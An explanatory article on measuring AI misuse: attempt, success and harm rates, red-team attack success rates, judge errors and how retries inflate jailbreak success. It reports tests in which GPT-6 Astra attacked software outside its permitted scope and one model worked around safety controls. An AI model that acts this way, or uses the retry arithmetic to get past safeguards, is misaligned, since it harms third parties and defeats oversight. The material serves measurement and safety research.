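# Attempt rate, success rate and harm rate in AI model failures

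## The three rates and what each one counts

The attempt rate, success rate and harm rate measure how AI models fail when people try to misuse them. The attempt rate is how often people try a given attack on a model. The success rate is how often the attack works. The harm rate is how often a successful attack gives someone usable help towards doing harm, beyond what they could have managed without the model. Researchers need all three to estimate the damage a weakness found in testing could do once millions of people have the model. Tests mostly yield a success rate, which is not enough on its own to estimate how many people the weakness will help.

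### An invented month of use

Suppose a chatbot handles 100 million conversations in a month. (All figures here are invented.) Users try a certain attack in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, or 1,000 times. The attack works 30% of the time, so the model fails 300 times. In 3 of those failures, or 1 in 100, the user gets something that adds to their ability to do harm.

A newspaper could report that a chatbot's protections fail 30% of the time. The company could reply that the attack appears in 0.001% of conversations, and a member of parliament could then ask why the company helps three would-be criminals a month. All three figures can be correct at once, yet 30% makes the product sound as if it barely works, and 0.001% makes the attack sound like a curiosity. Three cases a month would be a nuisance if they were slightly more convincing scam letters, but an emergency if they were people newly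 able to culture a dangerous pathogen. None of these figures measures how bad each case is, so that has to be assessed separately.

The press office's figure also falls when ordinary traffic grows. If the chatbot's traffic doubled without any new attackers, the attempt rate would halve to 0.0005%, but there would still be 300 failures and 3 cases.

### Failures, jailbreaks and uplift

A failure is any answer or action that the model's safeguards should have stopped, and a safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary developer with a typical set of safeguards: training that teaches the model to refuse, classifiers (separate programs that read requests and answers and block the harmful ones), identity checks, account bans, and cash rewards for people who report weaknesses.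 A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. A red team is a group of people or programs that tries to make a model fail so that the developer can study the failure.

A model can fail without a jailbreak, so the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) separates two kinds of test. A safety evaluation sends the model a plain hazardous request. A jailbreak evaluation sends the same request after an adversarial technique has altered it, to see whether the model now behaves worse. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to three small models that anyone can download. An AI evaluator judged that one of them, Vicuna-7B, complied with 24% of the requests and the other two with none. Anyone counting attempts therefore has to decide whether to include plain harmful requests. In the invented month,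 only conversations in which a user tries the attack count as attempts.

Uplift is what the model adds to a person's ability to do harm, compared with what that person could do without it. A model that breaks its rules but only repeats what any search engine would have found has failed, yet it has given its user no uplift. Uplift also depends on the user. Clymer and colleagues model misuse by novices, people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A trained chemist may already know the instructions that would help a novice.

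Their uplift figure is the yearly damage they would expect with an AI assistant, safeguards included, minus the yearly damage they would expect without one, so it covers more than one person's gain. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, likewise estimate the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI before they estimate what AI adds. In the definition of the harm rate, uplift means the individual user's gain, because each failure has to be classed by whether it helped somebody.

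### One frequency and two conditional probabilities

The attempt rate measures how often people make attempts. It is the number of attempts divided by the number of conversations, the number of users, or the length of some period.

The success rate and the harm rate are conditional probabilities. The success rate is P(failure | attempt), the probability of a failure given an attempt, and the harm rate is P(uplift | failure), the probability of uplift given a failure. The denominator is the number of attempts for the success rate and the number of failures for the harm rate. In the invented month, a 30% success rate means 30% of 1,000 attempts, or 300 failures. Someone who took it as a share of all conversations would expect 30 million failures.

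The success rate and the harm rate can each change while the danger stays the same, because their denominators are also outcomes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that another 1,000 people copy the attack badly from a video and all of them fail. The success rate drops from 30% to 15%, but the model has still failed 300 times. Better safeguards can also raise the harm rate. If the developer adds a filter that stops 200 of the 300 failures, all of them harmless, the harm rate triples from 1% to 3%, although as many people get usable help as before.

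The success rate a red team measures in a test is usually called the attack success rate, or ASR, and it depends on what the testers count as one attempt and one success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as survival in a clinical trial is an estimate of survival among future patients. For that probability to be meaningful, the testers have to specify what counts as success, which harmful goals the attackers pursue and how often, and under what conditions they work. They also need a judge, the person or program that decides whether a given answer is a success for the attacker, and the judge's verdicts only approximate the testers' criterion. The 30% in the invented month is instead the share of successes among attempts that users actually made, with whatever goals and skill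 they brought. A red team could test the same model with the same attack and get a quite different number.

### Numerator, denominator and period

Each rate needs a stated numerator, denominator and period. With a few more details, the invented month shows how much a rate depends on its denominator. Suppose its 100 million conversations come from 10 million users and contain 800 million user messages. The 1,000 attempts come from 250 people, who send 5,000 attacking messages in total. The model gives a forbidden answer once in each of 300 conversations, and 150 of the 250 people get at least one. The 3 cases of uplift involve 3 different people.

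| Unit of counting | Attempt rate | Success rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 5,000 of 800 million (0.000625%) | 300 of 5,000 (6%) | 3 of 300 (1%) |
| Conversation | 1,000 of 100 million (0.001%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 3 of 300 (1%) |
| User | 250 of 10 million (0.0025%) | 150 of 250 (60%) | 3 of 150 (2%) |

*All figures invented.*

The success rate ranges from 6% to 60% even though the model, the attack and the people are the same. The figures multiply to the same 3 cases only when they all come from the same row. For example, multiplying the 1,000 attempts in the conversation row by the 60% in the user row gives 600 failures, twice the true number.

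Test results have the same ambiguity. Nguyen and colleagues describe a common version of ASR that counts a goal as achieved if any of several responses to it passes the judge, so the result is a fraction of goals, not responses. This is closest to the user row, which counts a person who fails nine times and succeeds once as a success.

The length of the period also matters. Over a year at the same pace, the invented chatbot would see 12,000 attempts and 36 cases. There might be 3,000 attackers if new people tried every month, or still 250 if the same people kept coming back. With the same 250 people, the success rate per user would probably rise above 60%, since each person would have twelve months in which to succeed once. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that no one would accept a comparison of three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one.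 They find that similar mismatches are common when researchers compare attack success rates.

Other industries state the unit as part of the rule. Murray and colleagues cite the US aviation standard under which failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. They convert this to one catastrophic event in 114,155 aircraft years, meaning years of non-stop flying by a single aircraft. Anyone can convert between the two forms because the unit is explicit, which isn't possible with an unlabelled "30%".

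### The same split in information security

Security specialists were separating attempts from successes well before chatbots became targets. Jack Jones, then at the insurer Nationwide, began work on Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) in 2001, according to the FAIR Institute's *A VaR standard for cyber and operational risk*. The Open Group, the industry consortium that publishes *Risk Taxonomy* (2009), later turned the method into a technical standard. Part of the motive was a formula then in use, which set risk equal to threat times vulnerability divided by controls. The Open Group pointed out that the formula did not specify whether "threat" meant the force of an attack or the number of attacks, and that it omitted the size of the loss.

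FAIR defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". Its current definitions are in the FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025). Threat event frequency is how often, within a given period, someone or something acts in a way that may cause a loss. Susceptibility is the probability that such an event turns into a loss. Older texts call this "vulnerability", and the FAIR Institute's *FAIR Risk Terminology* reports that The Open Group accepts the words as synonyms. Threat event frequency and susceptibility together give loss event frequency, and loss magnitude is the size of the loss. The Open Group gives the example of a hacker who attacks a web server unsuccessfully, which is a threat event but not a loss event. The FAIR Institute's *Who (or What) Is Really a “Cyber Threat”* states that "the threat event is the attempt". The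 US standards body NIST also separates the likelihood that an attack begins from the likelihood that it then does damage, as the FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* notes.

The definitions include a time frame. The Open Group argued that almost any event is possible given enough time, so an analyst who names no period describes what could happen without saying how probable it is.

| FAIR term | In the invented month | Nearest of the three rates |
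|---|---|---|
| Threat event frequency | 1,000 a month | Attempt rate, multiplied by the volume of use |
| Susceptibility | 30%, if the failure itself is the loss | Success rate |
| Loss event frequency | 300 a month, on the same assumption | Attempt rate and success rate combined |
| Loss magnitude | No figure | None |
| No equivalent | 1% of failures | Harm rate |

The fit is loosest at the bottom of the table, because uplift is not yet a loss. The three people who got usable help in the invented month have a new ability, but some will lose interest or fail, and the police may catch others. If 1 in 30 went on to hurt someone (another invented figure), there would be one loss event every ten months, and susceptibility, the share of attempts that end in a loss, would be 0.01%. FAIR also allows a broader count, because the analyst defines the type of harm before starting. A company worried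 about its reputation, which is on FAIR's list of losses, could reasonably treat all 300 failures as loss events, though a public health agency would not.

The attempt rate also doesn't match FAIR's terms exactly. FAIR derives threat event frequency from how often a threat agent is in a position to act, which it calls contact, and the probability that the agent then acts. An attempt rate per conversation resembles that probability, but most of the 100 million conversations involve no threat agent. FAIR is broader than the three rates in one respect, because its threat agents include accidents and natural processes. It can therefore cover failures with no attacker, such as a model deleting the wrong files during legitimate work. For those failures, the count starts from exposures instead of attempts. An exposure is a situation in which a failure could occur though nobody is attacking.

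Recent models of AI risk share the same basic structure. Murray and colleagues multiply the frequency of triggering events by the probability that the whole sequence of events is completed and by the resulting harm, a practice they trace to Kaplan and Garrick (1981). Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use the number of attacks per year, the chance of success and the harm per success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) also distinguishes "volume uplift", where AI lets criminals launch more attacks, from "efficacy uplift", where each attack is more likely to succeed.

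But the attempts in these models are attempts at the crime. Anterola and colleagues count cyberattacks, and Clymer and colleagues count an attempt when a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. One such attempt might involve hundreds of jailbreaks or none. Clymer and colleagues' model represents safeguards as the extra hours an attacker must spend getting requests answered, not as a jailbreak success rate, so a red team's 30% would have to be converted into hours before the model could use it.

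## Attempt rate: how often an attack is tried

"Attempt" has at least four meanings. It can mean one prompt sent in the hope of getting past a safeguard; one person's series of retries, from the first refusal until that person succeeds or gives up; any use, by anyone, of one particular attack that a red team or a user has discovered; or a sustained project to cause harm. Clymer and colleagues use the last sense, with a two-week effort in mind, while most people who publish figures on jailbreaks mean something much smaller.

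The choice of what to count as an attempt can change the total by a factor of thousands. In an invented example, 10,000 people copy a jailbreak from a video in one month, send it twice each out of curiosity, then stop. In the same month, one person working full-time on culturing a pathogen sends 400 attacking prompts that they wrote themselves. That makes 20,400 attacking prompts, 10,001 series of retries, 20,000 uses of the jailbreak in the video, and one project. The curious people send 98% of the prompts but run none of the projects. If a second person began a similar project the next month, the number of projects would double while the number of prompts rose by 2%.

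A red team that wants to know how often users will try an attack it has found needs a count of the attack's uses. Only the developer has the logs needed for this count, and it would still have to recognise reworded versions of the attack. The public evidence measures only related quantities.

### What users admit to

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a survey of British adults who used a chatbot at least once a week. In June and July 2024, the researchers screened 3,270 adults from an online panel that roughly matched the population by age, gender and ethnicity. About 36% were regular users, and the researchers kept 906 of their survey responses after removing careless and hurried ones. Because people may jailbreak a chatbot without thinking of it as that, the researchers first asked whether the chatbot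 had ever refused a task. They then asked participants who said yes whether they had ever tried to make it produce what it had refused.

Of the participants, 114 had done so once and 117 several times. Together they make up 25% of the full sample, or 28% of the 834 people who gave a definite answer about refusals. Of these 231 people, 129 wanted to explore the chatbot's limits, 121 did it for fun and 120 wanted a particular piece of information, and some named more than one motive. One was writing a book with a gory scene, and another thought the chatbot had misread a harmless request.

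The survey counts people who have ever tried, so the 231 could have made a few hundred attempts or many thousands. Wanting information could mean research for a novel or for a poisoning, and the researchers did not ask which. They asked only people who had been refused, which leaves out anyone who jailbroke a chatbot without ever being refused. People planning a serious crime may not admit it in a paid survey, even an anonymous one. The chatbots were also those of mid-2024, whose safeguards differed from today's. The survey does show that a large minority of regular users had tried to get around a refusal, mostly for reasons that had little to do with harm.

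### What the logs and the forums record

Conversation logs don't depend on people's memory or candour. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) pooled six public collections containing 2,224,629 conversations. Two general collections supplied about 90% of them. The pool also included about 78,000 conversations from red-teaming events at the hacker conference DEF CON and about 91,000 from ShareGPT, a now-closed site where people posted their wildest chatbot exchanges.

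The researchers used a program to score the toxicity of the text in each conversation. They counted a jailbreak as unsuccessful if only the user's side scored above the threshold, and as successful if both sides did. They found 73,941 unsuccessful and 36,288 successful jailbreaks, together 5% of all conversations.

That 5% is not an attempt rate, because Creo and colleagues deliberately ignored what users intended, which is hard to establish from a log. Under their rule, a stream of insults can count as a jailbreak, while a polite request for a dangerous recipe probably does not. Even in the DEF CON and ShareGPT collections, most of the conversations they checked by hand were general-knowledge questions or tests of what the system could do, not jailbreak attempts. The 5% also depends on the mix of sources, so adding more conference transcripts would change it.

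Their analysis over time is more useful, though it covers only the one large collection with dates. In that collection, the toxicity of users' messages stayed about level, while the toxicity of the model's replies dropped in June 2023 and mostly stayed down. Creo and colleagues attribute the drop to updates of the underlying models. Toxicity is a crude proxy for attempts, but if it holds here, people kept trying about as often while the model complied less often, so better safeguards may not reduce attempts.

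The survey and the logs contain little information about people with criminal aims, whom security firms look for in underground markets. Stevens reports in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt* that, between July 2025 and July 2026, the security firm Bitsight found people sharing jailbreaks on forums, in code repositories and Telegram channels, and in marketplace-style conversations. Some of the prompts dated from 2023.

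Stevens's summary contains no counts, and a count of posts would be hard to convert into attempts because thousands of people might copy one advertisement, or nobody might. She calls the early material "noisy, unverified" and says it often didn't work. She describes users who now automate their retries and test several models at once. One such user can send more prompts in an afternoon than a thousand curious people who each paste in one, which is another reason to count people and projects separately from prompts.

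### Flags are not attempts

Developers see all the traffic on their own services, so they are in the best position to publish an attempt rate, but their 2026 figures mostly measure how often a safeguard fired.

In June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that hand suspicious requests to a less capable model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's early finding that more than 95% of sessions involved no such handover. The remaining share, under 5%, doesn't measure how often people attempted misuse, because harmless requests, such as a student's question about cell division, could also trigger a handover. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked and expected many false positives.

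The flag rate can differ a hundredfold between stages of a single system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a first classifier that uses little compute, screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate second one. The first stage can flag freely because it doesn't refuse anything. United Nations University's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent* reports that the first stage flags about 5.5% of exchanges and that the final system has a false-positive rate of 0.05%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives the 0.05% as a refusal rate, which would include any real attempts the system stopped, so the two descriptions agree only if almost nothing the system refused was a real attempt.

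A hypothetical detector shows why that is plausible. In the earlier example of a month with 100 million conversations, 1 in 100,000 is a real attempt, which makes 1,000 attempts. If the detector catches 99% of real attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent conversations, it flags 990 real attempts and 99,999 innocent conversations, because there are so many innocent ones. Only about 1% of the flags are real attempts. The flag rate is 0.101% and the attempt rate is 0.001%, so reporting flags as attempts overstates the attempt rate about a hundredfold.

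In principle the developer can correct for this. If r is the true attempt rate, s the share of attempts the detector catches and f the share of innocent conversations it flags, then

flag rate = r × s + (1 − r) × f

and therefore

r = (flag rate − f) / (s − f).

But when attempts are this rare, the estimate depends almost entirely on the false-flag rate, f. If the developer's tests put f at 0.101% instead of 0.100%, a relative error of 1%, the developer would expect 101,000 false flags. That is more than the total number of flags, so the formula would give a negative attempt rate.

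Reading a random sample of the flags works better. In a sample of 1,000, reviewers would find about 10 real attempts, give or take three or so, and could estimate that very roughly 1,000 attempts were caught in total. They still have to judge what the user was trying to do. In a review of 133 million contractor chats that had run without biological-weapons classifiers, for example, all but 62 of the 1,197 transcripts flagged as high risk came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

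Attempts that the detector misses make the figure too low. The 99% in the example would come from a test on known attacks. Suppose another 1,000 users try a new attack that the detector catches 1% of the time. The number of attempts doubles, but the number of flags rises by about 10, from 100,989. Sampling the flags would not reveal the change. Sampling unflagged conversations would in theory, but reviewers would have to read about 100,000 of them to expect to find one missed attempt.

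The attacks that work best are probably the most often missing from the record. In Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical set-up, the classifiers that block harmful requests also log them, so a request that gets past the classifiers leaves no entry. A developer could see its flag rate fall just after someone had found a way around the safeguards.

Some developers also publish individual cases. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) covers misuse of its models from December 2025 to August 2026. Each case is much closer to a project than to a single prompt, and Anthropic can describe what the person was trying to do. But the cases are not counted against any total, and they include only the people Anthropic noticed. Every person in these cases had used a Haiku, Sonnet or Opus model. Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, which have heavier safeguards against cyber misuse.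 Criminals may have avoided those two models, the safeguards may have stopped them too early for a case to develop, or Anthropic may not have noticed them. The attempt rate would be low in the first situation and could be high in the other two.

### What moves the rate

Unlike a success rate from a test, which describes a particular model and attack, an attempt rate depends on what people know, what they want and what else is available to them, so it can change even if the model stays the same.

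Publication probably has the largest effect on how often any single attack is tried. Before a jailbreak is published, only its discoverer can use it. Afterwards, anyone who can copy and paste can use it too. Creo and colleagues found that the jailbreaks in their logs were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations, on measures such as vocabulary, length and how easily the text compresses. They infer that ordinary users don't get past a certain level of sophistication on their own, and they warn that researchers who publish cleverer attacks could help them do so. They did not observe this happening, and their data would look the same if users kept to simple attacks because those worked.

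The people who find and share jailbreaks are often not the people who would use them to do harm. Clymer and colleagues make this point about the period after a model's release, when many more people look for weaknesses than any red team could employ. Curious users rarely run sustained misuse projects, but the jailbreaks they share can help people who do. The safety case still assumes that a newly released jailbreak doesn't change the number of misuse attempts. This assumption is easier to defend when an attempt means a two-week project than when it means a single use of the jailbreak.

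Ease of copying also affects how long people go on trying an attack. A prompt from 2023 that still circulates in 2026 will probably fail against most current models, but people keep pasting it in, which raises the attempt rate.

Better safeguards can increase the number of attack prompts. If a person keeps trying until an attack works, and each try succeeds independently with probability p, they will need 1/p tries on average. Lowering p from 6% to 3% raises that average from about 17 tries to about 33, so the same number of attackers would send twice as many prompts. The effect would be smaller in practice because real people give up, but a rising prompt count doesn't by itself mean there are more attackers.

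Refusals also provoke attempts. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, 231 of the 351 people whose chatbot had refused them something (about two-thirds) had tried to get around a refusal. A model that refuses many harmless requests therefore probably leads people to make attempts they would otherwise have had no reason to make. Biologists who encountered the early Fable 5 filters would be an obvious group to check for this effect.

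Bans reduce repeat attempts more than first attempts. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer suspends an account and warns its user before banning it. Without identity checks, a banned person can return under another name. The number of attacking prompts may then fall while the apparent number of attackers rises, because a person who returns twice is counted as three users.

People also move to other models. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading American models and ran into their safeguards. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), they used GLM 5.2 instead, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. Attackers have the same option. A developer's attempt rate could fall because attackers have switched to a model whose traffic nobody monitors. That would lower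 the developer's own risk estimate but might not make the public any safer.

### Failures with nobody attacking

Some failures involve no attacker. A chatbot may respond badly to a person in crisis, or an agent (a model that carries out tasks by running commands and using software) may do damage while pursuing a legitimate goal. To estimate frequency in these cases, the analyst starts by counting exposures, meaning situations in which the failure could occur, rather than attempts.

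OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) provides exposure rates of this kind. It estimates the shares of ChatGPT users and messages that show signs of three sorts of distress. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* uses that figure to convert two of the shares into numbers of people. The third conversion below uses the same arithmetic.

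| Signs of | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, so the rows don't add up to a total. The two percentages for suicide also use slightly different criteria. OpenAI counted users with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and messages with explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent.

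People in distress mostly have no reason to hide it from a detector, though many express it indirectly. But because such messages are rare, false positives can still distort estimates of how common they are. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one in 10,000 people, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It estimates that one in 10,000 messages suggests psychosis or mania. A detector that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 ordinary messages would produce the same figure even if there were no real cases. OpenAI calls the numbers its best current estimates and warns that they may change significantly.

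An exposure does not always lead to a failure, and OpenAI measured its published failure rates on harder conversations than those counted as exposures. Its automated graders judged that the updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI chose these conversations because models were likely to handle them badly, and it says the error rates do not represent average traffic. The other 9% therefore can't be used to estimate failures among the 1.2 million people counted as exposures.

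Exposure is harder to define for agents. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's newest flagship model for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI systems. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people's systems rely on. The researchers gave the model a cybersecurity exercise with a list of permitted targets, and they did not ask for a supply-chain attack. In the exercise, earlier approaches had failed and an internet connection seemed to have been left open by accident. Other models simulated every system that Astra appeared to reach, so no real software was at risk. The researchers also switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such behaviour.

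Souly and colleagues generated 100 scenarios and ran each one five times. Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The true shares in these scenarios could be higher, because some runs ended while the model was still stuck at an earlier stage. Astra also sometimes noted in its reasoning that its surroundings might be simulated, and Souly and colleagues think this may have contributed to some of the attacks.

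The 29.2% is the share of exposures that ended in an attack, and the researchers designed those exposures to elicit the behaviour. They told the model that wrote the scenarios which situations were likely to do so. In the ten scenarios where early testing had produced the most violations, Astra carried out the attack in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. In the same ten scenarios, it asked for permission in 82% of runs and always received an automatic message telling it to use its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated that message as approval. A person who answered "no" might have stopped many of those runs. Anyone counting real exposures would therefore have to record how the user worded the limits and whether anyone was there to reply.

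The test doesn't measure how often such situations arise in real use. Suppose people start 100 million agent tasks in a month and 1 in 10,000 resembles the test scenarios. At a rate of 29.2%, there would be 2,920 attacks before a classifier blocked any. If 1 in 10 million tasks resembled the scenarios, there would be about 3. Both exposure rates are invented. Souly and colleagues modelled their scenarios on real incidents in which models attacked outside systems during security tests, so such situations do occur. But a rate can't be calculated from a handful of incidents without the number of runs in which nothing happened.

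Rates are much lower in broader samples. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a separate simulation of 54,218 tasks in which Astra received 34 serious flags, or about 1 in 1,600. Sol, the older model, did worse, with 73. In its alignment assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored in internal use. These figures cover other kinds of misbehaviour, and the two companies' models differ. The denominators also include many tasks in which the model had no obstacle to get around, so each figure combines the frequency of exposure with the chance of failure. To separate the two, a developer would have to count the runs in its logs in which an agent was failing at its task, had a way around the obstacle, and was running unattended.

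## Success rate: how often the model fails when tried

Few people outside the developers see real attempts, so almost every published success rate is an attack success rate (ASR) from a test. Two red teams can run the same attack on the same model and report 3% and 30% without either making a mistake, because one gave the attacker a single try and the other gave twenty. Their results can also differ because they chose different requests or judges.

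### What an ASR estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formal definition of the probability that an ASR estimates. D is the distribution of attackers' goals, and C stands for their conditions, such as budget, knowledge and access to the model. The success criterion, s, assigns 1 to a response that counts as a success and 0 to any other. The success probability is then

α = P(s = 1), for a goal drawn from D and attacked under C.

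To estimate α, testers pick n requests to represent D, attack the model with each one, and have a judge mark each result 1 or 0. The ASR is the average mark:

ASR = (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) / n.

The estimate is noisy when n, the number of requests, is small. With 50 requests and a true success probability of 50%, the measured attack success rate (ASR) will fall between about 36% and 64% in 95 tests out of 100. More requests reduce this noise, but they don't correct for requests that misrepresent what attackers want or a judge that departs from the criterion.

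Badly chosen requests can make a model look unsafe when it sensibly answers harmless questions. Chouldechova and colleagues reread the 160 "harmful" requests in a well-cited comparison of jailbreaks and found that some were harmless, such as a question about how to use adult dating apps. The comparison had reported an ASR above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's rules for only one of the ten requests in that category. For two it clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

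The choice of requests also makes comparisons between subjects less reliable. If a test uses mild requests about adult content and extreme ones about hate speech, the two ASRs will differ even if the model's safeguards are equally strong in both areas.

### Tries, requests and hours

In an invented example, a red team sends each of 100 harmful requests to a model 20 times over ten hours. A judge marks 60 of the 2,000 responses as successes, and those 60 come from 30 of the requests.

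| What the team counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Responses | 60 of 2,000 (3%) |
| Requests, first response only | 3 of 100 (3%) |
| Requests with at least one success in 20 tries | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Hours of work | 6 successes an hour |

The 3% success rate applies to a user who tries once, and the 30% rate to one who keeps trying. The hourly figure is more useful when an attack takes skill to find but not to repeat.

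If every try succeeds independently with probability p, then k tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If the model has a 1% chance of failing on each independent try, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% in 10 tries, 60% in 90 tries and 98% in 392 tries (1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 0.98).

In 2023 Huang and colleagues compared their own jailbreaking method with an established one, GCG, on the model Llama 2 13B Chat, and reported attack success rates (ASRs) of 0.89 and 0.31. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, Huang's team generated 392 responses to each request for their own method (eight under each of 49 settings) and had a scoring program choose the most promising one for the judge. For GCG they generated one final response per request. If a request had a 1% chance of success per response, at least one of 392 responses would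 almost certainly succeed, so the two ASRs can't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 chances as well.

They also sent the 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without any jailbreak, 50 times each, with the model set to give highly random output. For 83% of the requests, at least one response succeeded. In the original comparison, which allowed about 50 tries per jailbreak, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on this model and most of the others scored below 60%. The judges differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Some of the 83% comes from harmless requests, since a single plain try had already scored 31% in the original study. Even so, a jailbreak that gets 50 tries should have to beat a plain request repeated 50 times.

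### Equal averages, different results under retries

In the invented test, the average chance of success was 3% per try. If every request had the same 3% chance, about 46 of the 100 would have succeeded at least once in 20 tries. Only 30 did, which suggests that some requests were much more likely to succeed than others.

Suppose, as an extreme example, that model A complies with each harmful request 5% of the time, while model B always complies with 5 requests out of 100 and never with the other 95. If a test sends each request once, both models have an ASR of about 5%. If it sends each request 50 times and counts any compliance as a success, the ASR is about 92% for model A and still 5% for model B.

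Neither model is safer in every situation. Model B gives its five answers to anyone who asks once, and never gives any others. Model A gives nearly everything to a patient attacker, but if the developer bans people after three tries, an attacker will succeed on only about 14% of their requests.

Attacks can differ in the same way. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, ran two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini with 159 harmful requests. The attack that did worse with one try had overtaken the other by 15 tries. At 1,000 tries, it had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the other attack.

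Feng and colleagues assume that each request has its own fixed chance of success and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They show that for a large number of tries, N,

ASR(N) ≈ 1 − c × N^(−a),

where c and a depend on the shape of the curve. The share of requests still unbroken is c × N^(−a), so it shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of tries doubles. If a is 0.4, each doubling removes about 24% of the unbroken requests. The value of a depends on how many requests have a chance close to zero, which an ASR from one try per request can't reveal.

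The formula lets testers estimate the effect of many tries from a smaller test. Using 100 tries per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the ASR at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points across twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. A simpler method, which puts the share of tries that succeeded for each request into the retry formula, was off by 12 points. It assumes that a request that failed 100 times will never succeed, when it may have a small chance of success. The study covers two models, GPT-4.1-mini and the small Llama-3.1-8B. It also assumes that tries are independent, so someone who learns from each refusal should succeed more often than the formula predicts.

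### How the judge changes the figure

So far the judge has been reliable, but real judges make mistakes, which distort an ASR in the same way that a detector's mistakes distort its flag rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unsuccessful responses that it wrongly marks as successes. The average ASR over many tests is

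E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

This equals α only if the judge makes no mistakes or if the two kinds happen to cancel out.

Chouldechova and colleagues use the formula to compare two systems that each fail half the time. Their hypothetical judge classifies 80% of the responses from each system correctly, but the expected ASR is 46% for one and 60% for the other. These figures imply that the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. Reporting only the judge's overall accuracy would not have shown this difference in its error rates.

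As with flags, false positives matter most when real successes are rare. In a hypothetical case where a model fails in 1% of responses and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, the ASR would be about 5.9%. Halving the true failure rate would lower the ASR only to about 5.4%.

Retries also increase this error. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge that wrongly marks 1% of unsuccessful responses as successful. If it scores 50 responses to each request and its mistakes are independent, it will record a successful attack for about 39.5% of the requests even if the model never fails.

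Nguyen and colleagues also measured how much the choice of judge matters. They had Llama 2-7B answer 50 harmful requests 100 times each, with no jailbreak and an ordinary level of randomness, and counted a request as a success if at least one answer passed.

| Judge | What it checks | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | Whether the answer lacks a standard refusal phrase | 100% |
| Trained classifier | A risk score for the most promising answer | 80% |
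| Qwen3, a language model | Whether the answer is specific and convincing, following a written rubric | 50% |
| One researcher's informal reading | The researcher's own judgement | About 42% |

The 100% figure means only that every request got at least one answer without a listed refusal phrase, and some of those answers were incoherent. The 42% figure wasn't based on a written criterion, so it can't be treated as the correct value when judging the others. Still, it was close to the language model's figure, and the tested model, which refused nearly every plain request on the first try, eventually complied with a large share of them.

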